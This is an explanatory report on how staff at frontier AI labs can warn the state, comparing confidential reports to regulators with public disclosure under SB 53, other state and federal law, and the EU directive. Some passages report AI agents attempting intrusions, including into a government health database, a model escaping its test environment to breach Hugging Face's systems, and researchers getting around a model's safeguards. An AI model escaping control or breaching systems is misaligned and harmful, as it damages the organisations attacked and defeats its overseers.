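# Confidential Reports to Regulators and Public Disclosure by AI Lab Staff: Which Leads to State Action

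## Two ways to warn the state, and how to tell whether it acted

Staff at AI companies who believe their employer is taking dangerous risks can warn the state in two broad ways. They can tell an authority in confidence, or they can tell the public and hope that officials take notice. Scholars call both whistleblowing. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) quotes a definition that covers any current or former member of an organisation who discloses "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" to people or bodies able to do something about them. Those recipients include both regulators and newspapers.

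The companies concerned are mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer with yearly revenue above $500 million counts as large and has heavier duties.

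Suppose that someone at such a company sees test results that frighten them. The possible recipients differ a great deal in what they can do with the news:

- The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities markets. It pays people whose tips lead to large penalties between 10 and 30% of the money, and it can punish a company that misleads investors. A dangerous model is not in itself its business.
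- The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives reports of "critical safety incidents", four kinds of event that SB 53 lists. It must review the reports that developers send, may review those from the public, and can pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. It cannot take a company to court for a penalty. Only the state's Attorney General can do that, for up to $1 million per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's note.
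- AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff are probably the officials best able to follow a technical warning, but their main job is testing, and orders come from elsewhere in government.

Offices with legal power rarely also have the expertise to evaluate reports. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that OES and the Attorney General still need access to specialists who can evaluate what they receive. The law also has a gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), published a few months before SB 53 passed, pointed out that a company could create an obvious risk by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy, without breaking any law. SB 53 has since narrowed the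 gap in California by requiring large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. That duty does not bind smaller developers or cover dangers that a company's framework leaves out, so an agency that learns of such a case in confidence may still have nothing to enforce. A journalist has no legal powers, but press coverage can reach legislators, who can change the law.

Whistleblowing can also harm the employee. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases dating from 1978 to 2020. Between 57 and 67% of them suffered retaliation (the range reflects gaps in the records), between 43 and 57% damaged their career prospects, and four received death threats. Only 13% reported anonymously, so these figures mostly reflect what happens to whistleblowers whose names are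 known, and they give little idea of how much secrecy would have protected them. But an employee who reports in confidence may never learn whether anyone read the report, and an official who ignores it faces no public embarrassment.

### The routes, and how they mix

A *confidential report* is information that someone gives to an authority that neither publishes it nor names the source. The report need not be anonymous, since the authority may know who the source is. NASA has long collected confidential accounts of aviation safety incidents for the Federal Aviation Administration. SB 53 similarly protects reports from staff and developers by exempting them from California's public records law.

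A *public disclosure* makes a warning, or the information behind it, public, for example through a resignation statement, open letter or interview. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers quit both OpenAI and Anthropic in a single week of February 2026 and made their warnings public. A *leak* is a public disclosure in which an insider, often unnamed, passes internal information to a journalist without the company's permission.

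A *company report* is information about its own systems that a firm gives a government or publishes. Bommasani and colleagues note that most information shared about developers' practices is deliberately disclosed by the developers, and that employees speak up only in exceptional circumstances. Some company reports are compulsory. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must tell OES about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. A company report can be as confidential as an employee's tip, and officials can act on it as quickly. But it isn't evidence of what happens when an employee speaks up independently. Several of the strongest government moves of 2026 concerned incidents that companies had reported themselves, so attributing those moves to staff would overstate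 the effect of employee disclosures.

Few cases stay within one category. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers took their first tip outside the organisation, and over 80% had gone outside by their last. People try a confidential channel, wait, and then turn to a more public one. A confidential complaint can also end up in a newspaper, as the 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's exit agreements did. The date of each stage helps show which one led the state to act. If officials acted before anything was published, the confidential report is more likely to be the cause, but if they did nothing until the story ran, publicity probably was.

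### Five grades of state action

Officials often respond to a warning with a meeting, a letter of thanks or a worried speech. These responses don't oblige a company to do anything, and the scale below excludes them. It begins with the state asking questions.

1. **Inquiry.** Officials ask for information or hold hearings. Christopher Wylie's public account of how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles set off, in Katyal's telling, a series of federal inquiries.
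2. **Formal investigation.** An agency opens a case, usually with powers to demand evidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed one into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies on 30 September 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).
3. **Enforcement or order.** The state goes to court or issues a command against a particular company. In mid-November 2026 California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, alleging in the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards.
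4. **New binding rule.** The state changes what a whole class of companies must do. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is an example.
5. **Halt to training or release.** On 12 June 2026 a federal directive led Anthropic to disable its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer, as the company announced in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

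Some actions could fit two grades. The June directive was formally an export control that barred foreign nationals from using the models, which would make it an order against one company. But Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everybody, so the directive's effect puts it at grade 5. A lawsuit binds nobody until a court rules or the company settles, and it is grade 3 because the state has committed itself to using force of law.

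A high grade also doesn't mean the state's action was wise or lasting. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read the research behind the June directive, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the research contained (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions after less than three weeks.

### Why the visible record misleads

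Confidential reports that work may never become known. The SEC protects its informants' identities. California will publish nothing about the reports it receives under SB 53 until January 2027 at the earliest, and after that only anonymised totals once a year. A shortage of famous confidential reports is therefore weak evidence of how often they work. Failed reports are hidden too, so it is hard to guess whether the known cases make confidential reporting look more or less effective than it is.

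An invented example shows how misleading the known cases can be. Suppose staff send 100 confidential reports and officials act on 10. Reporters hear about 3 of those 10 and none of the 90 that failed. Over the same period, staff issue 20 public warnings, all of which reporters can see, and officials act on 2. Each route works one time in ten. Counting known successes gives 3 for confidential reports and 2 for public warnings, which looks roughly even, although the real figures are 10 and 2. If success rates are calculated from the known cases, they come to 3 out of 3 and 2 out of 20, so confidential reports seem to work almost always.

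The record of public disclosures is distorted in a different way, because people remember the ones that had effects. Wylie is a standard example of a technology whistleblower partly because inquiries followed, while an engineer whose open letter had no effect is unlikely to appear in a law review article. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem in their own data. They drew their cases at random, but from published lists of notable whistleblowers, and all 30 tips in the sample succeeded. They also suspect that few of their subjects were anonymous because a named person makes a better news story and so is more likely to become famous. Their figures on retaliation and motive are still useful, but it would be circular to use them as evidence that speaking openly gets results. A partial remedy is to start from a list of warnings and check what followed each, including those that led to nothing.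 This is feasible for public warnings about AI since 2024, but mostly not for confidential reports.

The remaining difficulty is that triggers bunch together. September 2026 is the worst case so far:

- On 14 September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.
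- On 23 September newspapers and broadcasters reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had tried to breach further targets, among them an Australian government health database. The reports appear among the footnotes of Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four non-profit groups against five AI companies.
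- On 28 September OpenAI cancelled a model release over safety concerns. Executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic had by then proposed coordinated slowdowns, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026) recounts.
- On 29 September technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House, one day before news of the FTC investigation, as Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, observed.

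That same month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. The dates are consistent with crediting the FTC investigation to Coxon, the press, the watchdog or the companies' own admissions, so they don't show what prompted it.

### Working out what moved the officials

The first thing to check is the order of events, though it can rule out a cause more easily than confirm one. The relevant dates are when officials acted, which can be well before the public heard. The FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September but had opened it "this summer", before most of the September events and perhaps all of them. The order is clearer in California. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) dates the announcement of its formal investigation to August, so no September resignation can have caused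 it, although public alarm may have hastened the subpoena that followed at the end of September.

The next kind of evidence is what officials said prompted them to act. California cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The FTC had not disclosed even the scope of its inquiry. Stated reasons deserve some weight, but they favor public causes, because an agency that has promised to protect a source will, if it can, cite something that was already in the newspapers. If an agency doesn't mention a confidential tip, that is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't receive one.

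The last check is what officials were already doing when the warning arrived. A warning received during an investigation did not start that investigation, but it may help by speeding it up or widening it.

The June directive shows how these checks work on a single case. The warning behind it was private, though it came from another company rather than from lab staff. Researchers at Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with cloud computing, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive then met White House officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, and the directive came soon afterwards. The press reported Amazon's role only the next day, so publicity about the finding cannot have prompted the decision.

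The government's letter cited national security without giving details. The clearest statement of the cause comes from Anthropic, which said later that month that Amazon's report had sparked the government's concerns. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) describes officials as increasingly worried ever since Anthropic itself warned, earlier in the year, that its Mythos model was adept at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Amazon's private warning very probably determined when the halt came. But Anthropic's public report had already raised concern months earlier, and without it the same call from Amazon might have led to an inquiry at most.

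## Whom the law lets AI staff tell

Amazon's chief executive could take a warning to the White House without risking his job, but an AI company employee who did the same might well be fired. In nearly all of the United States, an employer can fire a worker for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and embarrassing the company in front of outsiders is a common one. Whistleblower statutes make narrow exceptions. Each protects only certain people who tell certain recipients about certain problems, and someone who falls outside any one of these limits has no claim, however serious the danger.

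A disclosure that no statute protects can still be legal. No general American law stops an engineer from telling a newspaper about a dangerous model, but the company can fire the engineer for it and can sue over a broken confidentiality agreement or a revealed trade secret. The list of recipients a statute covers is therefore good evidence of which route its drafters wanted staff to take, and American legislators have mostly preferred confidential reports. The list is much weaker evidence of which route leads to state action, because a legislature can protect reports to an office that has little power to act on them.

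### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its staff protections in the state's Labor Code. They apply to "covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as the theft of a model, loss of control over one, or a model deceiving its own developer.

It is not yet clear which staff that definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because one kind of incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to a loss of property. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who handle catastrophic risks. Neither reading covers contractors, although developers often hire them to attack models in search of flaws and to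 run safety evaluations.

The employer must also be a frontier developer, and it isn't always clear which companies are. In January 2026 the institute counted only two companies publicly known to have passed the law's computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI. Others may have passed it without announcing it, and their staff would be more likely than outsiders to know.

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". That term has a long definition. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk that the model will contribute materially to a single incident in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or in which property damage exceeds $1 billion. The model must also do at least one of these things:

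- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The institute notes that the definition excludes a cyberattack directed by a human, whatever its scale, and hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to that exclusion because the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful too.

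Luskin and the institute disagree about how hard the test is to meet. The institute regards "reasonable cause to believe" as friendly to whistleblowers and normal for California, while Luskin thinks the law requires more than a good-faith concern. Both are partly right. The standard of belief is ordinary, but the employee has to believe that a mass-casualty event or a billion-dollar loss is a material possibility, and few people can estimate that probability with any confidence.

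Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an employee who foresaw a real incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. This was the right kind of event for SB 53, because the model escaped control and attacked another company. But an employee who predicted only an intrusion at one firm would have struggled to show a risk of more than $1 billion in damage, and would have needed to argue that the same behaviour could cause far more damage elsewhere.

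### The recipients, and what they can do

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a problem to the Attorney General, "a federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services (OES) or the press. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

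The omission of OES is odd, because companies must send their own incident reports there. However, California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a breach of law to a government agency, including OES. A safety researcher is therefore protected when telling OES that the company has broken SB 53, but has no clear protection for telling it that a model is dangerous.

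The statute doesn't define "federal authority." CAISI probably qualifies because it is part of the federal government. Luskin and the institute both doubt whether a member of Congress does. Luskin also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means the California or the US Attorney General, though this matters little because the US Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway.

The bigger problem is that these officials may lack the power to act on a report. California's Attorney General can sue if a report reveals a breach of SB 53, but the institute sees no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene if it reveals a danger without a breach. The institute also found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over such risks. SB 53's boldest step was to protect warnings about dangers that break no law, but the officials who receive reports are least equipped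 to act on those warnings. The Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, so the most likely results are an inquiry or, eventually, a new rule.

Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report. Each quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. The channel may lead companies to fix some problems before any official hears of them. The institute suspects that companies could often work out who wrote a report, because so few people are eligible to use the channel.

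### If the company retaliates

If a company punishes an employee for a protected report, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues, and must weigh the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether to do so. An appeal does not suspend that order. The judge can also award lawyers' fees to an employee who wins.

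The financial remedies are weaker. Luskin criticizes SB 53 for not specifying back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, although the institute reads the law together with the rest of the Labor Code and concludes that a successful plaintiff could recover damages. The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a large developer and one hundredth of the cap for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. SB 53 also does not expressly address equity, which is often a substantial part of AI staff's pay and which a company may threaten to take back.

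### How secret a staff report is

Staff reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot force their release. The exemption does not require officials to keep secret who wrote them, and the institute counts the lack of any general duty of confidentiality among the law's weaknesses.

The one exception is that covered employees may use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Under existing law, officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025). The protection is weaker after that. Before passing a staff report to another part of government, the Attorney General must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, a list that omits the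 risk to the employee.

From January 2027, the Attorney General will produce anonymised yearly totals for the staff reports that the office has reviewed, and OES will do so for incidents. The Attorney General's summary could be the first official count of confidential warnings from AI staff, but the statute does not require it to include what officials did about them. In the invented example of 100 confidential reports and 10 successes, the summary could give the number of reports without showing that 10 succeeded.

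### The narrowing of September 2025

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet that compared successive versions. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, limited protection to employees in safety roles. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the removal of contractors among changes meant "to address opposition concerns". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the outlet that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved.

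Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the fullest explanation. Companies had pressed Wiener's team about bad publicity and trade secrets, and Gandhi feared that if too many people qualified, more would abuse the protections. Those are reasonable grounds for not protecting leaks to newspapers, but poor grounds for stopping a contractor from telling the Attorney General in confidence, since the legislature could have kept contractors' reports from the public, as it did with covered employees' reports.

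SB 53 lets covered employees report a catastrophic risk before anything has gone wrong. The Public Press therefore overstates the law's limits when it reports that SB 53 mostly protects staff only after someone has died or been injured, and when its comparison with other industries lists the law as giving no protection before harm occurs. Most kinds of critical safety incident do involve actual harm, but the law uses that term to determine whose job qualifies. The protections that were lost concerned who qualifies and how large a danger must be.

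SB 53 also helped staff outside the safety teams by turning several safety promises into legal duties. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who tells the government about a breach of a legal duty. The Institute for Law & AI's examples are a company misleading the public about its safety practices, failing to report an incident, or ignoring its own published framework. Before SB 53, an engineer who noticed such conduct often could not point to a law it broke.

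### New York and Illinois

New York appears at first to have weakened its protections for AI staff. Its original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version of March 2026, which takes effect in January 2027, has no such section.

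But New York also has a general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, which is in some ways stronger than SB 53. It protects employees, former employees and contractors in any industry who tell a supervisor or a public body about something they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Its main drawback is that people must usually try to tell their employer before going to the government, with exceptions, including one for imminent and serious danger. Like SB 53, it does not protect people who take their story to a newspaper.

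Illinois adopted a third approach. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it too takes effect in January 2027, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, follows California's wording closely but also protects reports to Illinois's emergency agency. The state's general Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who tells a government agency, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger, so a product engineer in Chicago can report a danger that one in San Francisco cannot.

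SB 315 also adds one sentence to that general act, forbidding an employer to retaliate against an employee for disclosing, in good faith, "any violation" of the new AI law. Unlike the main provisions around it, this sentence does not specify who must receive the information, so on its face it would protect an employee who told a newspaper.

Some precedent supports that reading. In 2015 the US Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to flight security. The main protection in the federal statute he relied on also doesn't list who may receive a disclosure. But that statute covers only government staff, and an Illinois court could decide that the legislature meant to protect only reports to officials. Even if read broadly, the sentence protects only reports of breaches of the AI law, so it doesn't cover warnings about dangers that break no rule.

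The Illinois text also appears to contain a drafting error. The text exempts covered employees' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the cross-reference leads to an unrelated section. A court would probably overlook the error, but a worried employee might want it corrected before making a report.

### Federal law and the bill before Congress

No federal statute specifically protects AI staff. The strongest law they might use is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which protects people who report breaches of securities law and gives them double back pay if their employer retaliates. This protection depends on whom they tell. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, told senior managers about suspected breaches and lost his job before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because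 it defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC.

An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, does protect internal reports, but mainly at companies with publicly traded securities. Employees can win ordinary back pay but must first complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. The law does not protect leaks to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two auditors Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper.

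AI staff are better off telling the SEC before anyone else if the problem falls under the SEC's authority. A dangerous model does so only when the company has misled investors about it.

The main proposal to fill the gap is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill has no 50-casualty threshold. The employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in would have a much easier case under it, provided they reasonably believed that the company was not dealing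 with the danger properly.

Protected reports can go to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, and people inside the company with the power to act. The press is again not on the list. Congress is the important addition because it can hold hearings and write binding rules. A confidential letter to a senator can lead to a public hearing without the employee calling a reporter.

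An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could sue in federal court, before a jury, if no final decision came within 180 days. The employee could win reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

The bill has gained support but has not advanced. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that a coalition of 22 groups wrote in support of it to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. Steptoe's *Federal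 Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the original bill as "Introduced" on 3 August 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current two-year term ends in early January 2027.

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but find three gaps in it. First, it would make a silencing agreement unenforceable against someone who had spoken, but it would not punish a company for imposing one. An SEC rule already does this in finance. Without such a penalty, the bill would not help a frightened researcher who has not yet decided to speak. Second, it would not cover unpaid outside testers, whose access a company can cut off. Third, it does not mention equity, so a court would have to decide whether taking back an employee's shares counts as retaliation.

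### Europe's conditional protection for going public

The European Union is the one major jurisdiction with clear rules for when AI staff can go to the press and keep their protection. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and others who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered people who report breaches of the AI Act.

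Under the directive, a person can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, which must keep their identity confidential. The directive protects public disclosure in two situations. In the first, the person has already reported to an authority, with or without an internal report, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. An authority has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. In the second, the person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or have little chance of working. Officials might be colluding with the company, for example.

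The EU directive still requires a breach, or reasonable grounds to suspect one. This is less of an obstacle than in California, because the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a company that ignores a grave danger will often be breaking that duty. Geography is a bigger obstacle, because the directive works through the employment laws of member states. A researcher in Dublin or Paris can rely on it, but a colleague in San Francisco probably can't.

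Under the directive, public disclosure is mainly a fallback for when a confidential report has failed. Cases brought under it should therefore show when an authority first heard of the problem, how long it did nothing and when the public found out. Researchers need that sequence to separate the effects of confidential reports from those of public disclosure. American law gives staff no comparable reason to report confidentially first.

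### One memo, two employees

Suppose that a safety researcher and a product engineer at a frontier developer in San Francisco have the same internal memo. Its author writes that an unreleased model can run cyberattacks without supervision, and estimates that a single attack could cause several billion dollars in damage. Managers have read the memo and plan to release the model anyway. The company's published framework doesn't forbid the release.

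In a second version, the memo also shows that the company publicly claimed to have completed a risk assessment it never ran. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and this claim would be one. The table shows the protection California's whistleblower statutes offer in each case, assuming the researcher is a covered employee.

| Recipient | Researcher, danger only | Engineer, danger only | Either of them, danger and false statement |
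|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Federal agency | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
| OES | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Own manager | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Newspaper | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

With the first version, the researcher can send the memo's contents to the Attorney General, and no confidentiality agreement can lawfully prevent it. The engineer has the same evidence but no statutory protection for using it. Luskin thinks staff whom SB 53 leaves out would be helped by California's common law, which lets workers sue over dismissals that violate public policy. But such a claim would be slower and less certain than one under SB 53, so the engineer would do better to let the researcher send the report.

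The false statement changes the engineer's position because there is now a breach of law to report. It also helps with trade secrets, because since 2016 federal law has given people immunity for revealing them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. Neither employee would have that immunity if they gave the memo to a reporter. If the company had repeated the false claim to investors, either employee, whatever their job title, could also gain Dodd-Frank's protection by taking the memo to the SEC.

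The researcher therefore has a strong legal reason to take either version of the memo to the Attorney General rather than a newspaper, but the engineer has that reason only with the second version. California's whistleblower statutes don't protect an engineer who discloses the first version to either one, so an engineer who doubts that officials would act has less to lose by calling a journalist.

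## Models of how officials respond to reports, and experiments that test them

If the law protects an engineer neither for reporting to a regulator nor for going public, the engineer should care mainly about which recipient is more likely to act. On this question, political scientists have studied why legislators look into some problems and ignore others. Economists have modelled informants who fear retaliation and tested parts of the models on students and factory workers. This research concerns government agencies, fraud and harassment, so its results apply only partly to AI companies.

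### Fire alarms and police patrols

A legislature can oversee a government agency by inspecting it regularly or by waiting for people to complain about it. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called regular inspection a "police patrol" and reliance on complaints a "fire alarm", and argued that legislators have good reasons to prefer fire alarms. Legislators who patrol spend much of their time on decisions that nobody objects to, and they still miss violations because they can examine only a sample. With fire alarms, the people who stand to lose from an agency's decisions monitor it at their own expense, and legislators can take credit for stepping in when those people complain.

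SB 53 relies mostly on alarms. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents and allows covered employees to report dangers, but it doesn't provide for routine inspections. Testing by AI safety institutes is closer to a patrol. The case for alarms assumes that people can tell when they are in danger. A factory owner soon notices a costly new regulation, but members of the public don't know about an unreleased model that might harm them, and almost everyone able to raise the alarm works for the company that built the model.

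In the fire-alarm model, confidential reports and public disclosures are both alarms, but different people hear them, which affects how much an official gains by responding. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point out that congressional committees often answer alarms to look good to interest groups and constituents. Answering a confidential report does less for an official's image, because any credit comes later, if the report leads to a hearing or a lawsuit. Voters also won't blame an official for ignoring a report they don't know about. Considering only officials' motives, the model therefore implies that they are more likely to respond to public disclosure.

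Hall and Miler (2008) observed that scholars understood the rules that let people raise alarms much better than they understood individual legislators' decisions to intervene. This is partly because much intervention is easy to overlook. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds signs that Congress oversees the executive branch far more often, and in more ways, than earlier studies assumed, and treats oversight as partly symbolic. Anyone who counts only hearings will therefore probably miss some responses to private warnings. They may also overrate some responses to public ones, since a legislator can hold a hearing to show concern and then take no action against the company.

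### Resignation as exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with a declining organisation can leave it (exit) or complain (voice). Loyalty keeps them inside for longer and makes them more likely to complain, and managers listen more carefully to people who could leave. In these terms, a confidential report is voice without exit. A researcher who quietly moves to another company uses exit without voice and tells officials almost nothing, while one who resigns with a public statement uses both.

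Hirschman also saw that leaving doesn't always free people from what they objected to. Someone who switches to a better brand of toaster has solved the problem, but parents who move their children out of a failing public school still have to live among the people it educates badly. A researcher who quits an AI company over a risk of catastrophe is still exposed to that risk, and so has good reason to keep fighting the company from outside.

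But employees who leave lose their access, and what they know goes out of date quickly in a field that changes month by month. Someone who reports in confidence and stays can report again. Resignations may also change who is left to report. *Quitting in Protest*, a formal model of civil servants whose president imposes policies they dislike, predicts that moderates are the most likely to quit, while some extremists wait for a president who will let them shape policy. If AI companies worked the same way, each wave of resignations would remove the moderate staff whose confidential reports officials would find easiest to believe. The analogy is weak in one respect, because companies have no scheduled elections for extremists to wait for.

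In some professions, hardly anyone resigns in protest. *Exit as Voice* (The Strategy Bridge, 2020) reports that no active-duty US general or admiral had resigned on principle, as opposed to retiring early, in the previous twenty years. Because such resignations are so rare, they should attract attention when they happen, but researchers also have very few cases to study.

Survey experiments could help show whether quitting a job makes a person's warning more persuasive. *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* used nearly 12,000 interviews to test whether endorsements from military figures change Americans' attitudes to proposed uses of force. Because it tested endorsements, it can't isolate the effect of giving up a job. To measure that effect, a survey would have to show some people a warning from a serving researcher and others the same warning from one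 who had just quit. Ideally, the respondents would be officials.

### When quitting is convincing

The theory of costly signalling, which the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s, gives a reason why quitting might persuade an official. Some people who warn about a dangerous model believe what they say, while others may want attention or revenge on a manager. An official can't tell directly who is sincere, but quitting separates the two groups if insincere people would lose more by quitting than they would gain, and sincere people would accept that loss to have their warning taken seriously.

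A hypothetical researcher earns $600,000 a year and would lose $1.5 million in shares if she left now. She expects to be out of work for six months, so quitting would cost her $300,000 in pay plus the shares, or $1.8 million. If an insincere colleague in the same position could make only $400,000 from speeches and a book after quitting, he would stay. A sincere colleague would give up as much as $3 million to get officials to act, so she would quit. An official who knows these figures can conclude that anyone who quits over the danger is sincere.

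The conclusion depends on whether she would lose her shares by quitting. If she already owns them, quitting costs only $300,000, and the insincere colleague would quit too, so a resignation would not show sincerity. If she would lose $4 million in shares, the total cost is $4.3 million and even the sincere colleague stays. The official might then take the lack of resignations as a sign that all is well, when nobody could afford to resign. A resignation would also be weaker evidence if a rival company offered to replace the lost shares.

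Officials rarely know how much pay and how many shares a researcher gives up by resigning. They would have needed to know this about Jacob Coxon to judge how much his resignation from Anthropic showed about his sincerity. A resignation can show only sincerity, and a sincere researcher can still misread a test result. Ten researchers who resign over the same result can all have misread it.

A confidential report looks like a weaker signal than public disclosure, since the sender risks little if the secret holds. But it also brings no fame, so even a small risk of discovery may be enough to deter an insincere informant, who has almost nothing to gain. Someone who hopes for an SEC reward, however, has a motive to exaggerate, although the SEC pays only if its case succeeds.

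Confidential informants also have less need to signal anything, because they can often show officials the evidence. A researcher can send test results to an attorney general for specialists to check, but publishing the same results risks a lawsuit over trade secrets, so a researcher who goes public usually has to describe the danger in general terms. Officials should therefore find public resignations more convincing about motive and confidential reports more convincing about facts, at least when the officials have someone who can understand the documents.

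### Hiding the informant among other inspections

Confidentiality protects an informant only if the company can't work out who talked. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model an authority that relies on messages from a potential whistleblower who fears retaliation by the suspect. They show that the authority's response can expose the whistleblower, so people stop reporting if the authority follows their messages too closely.

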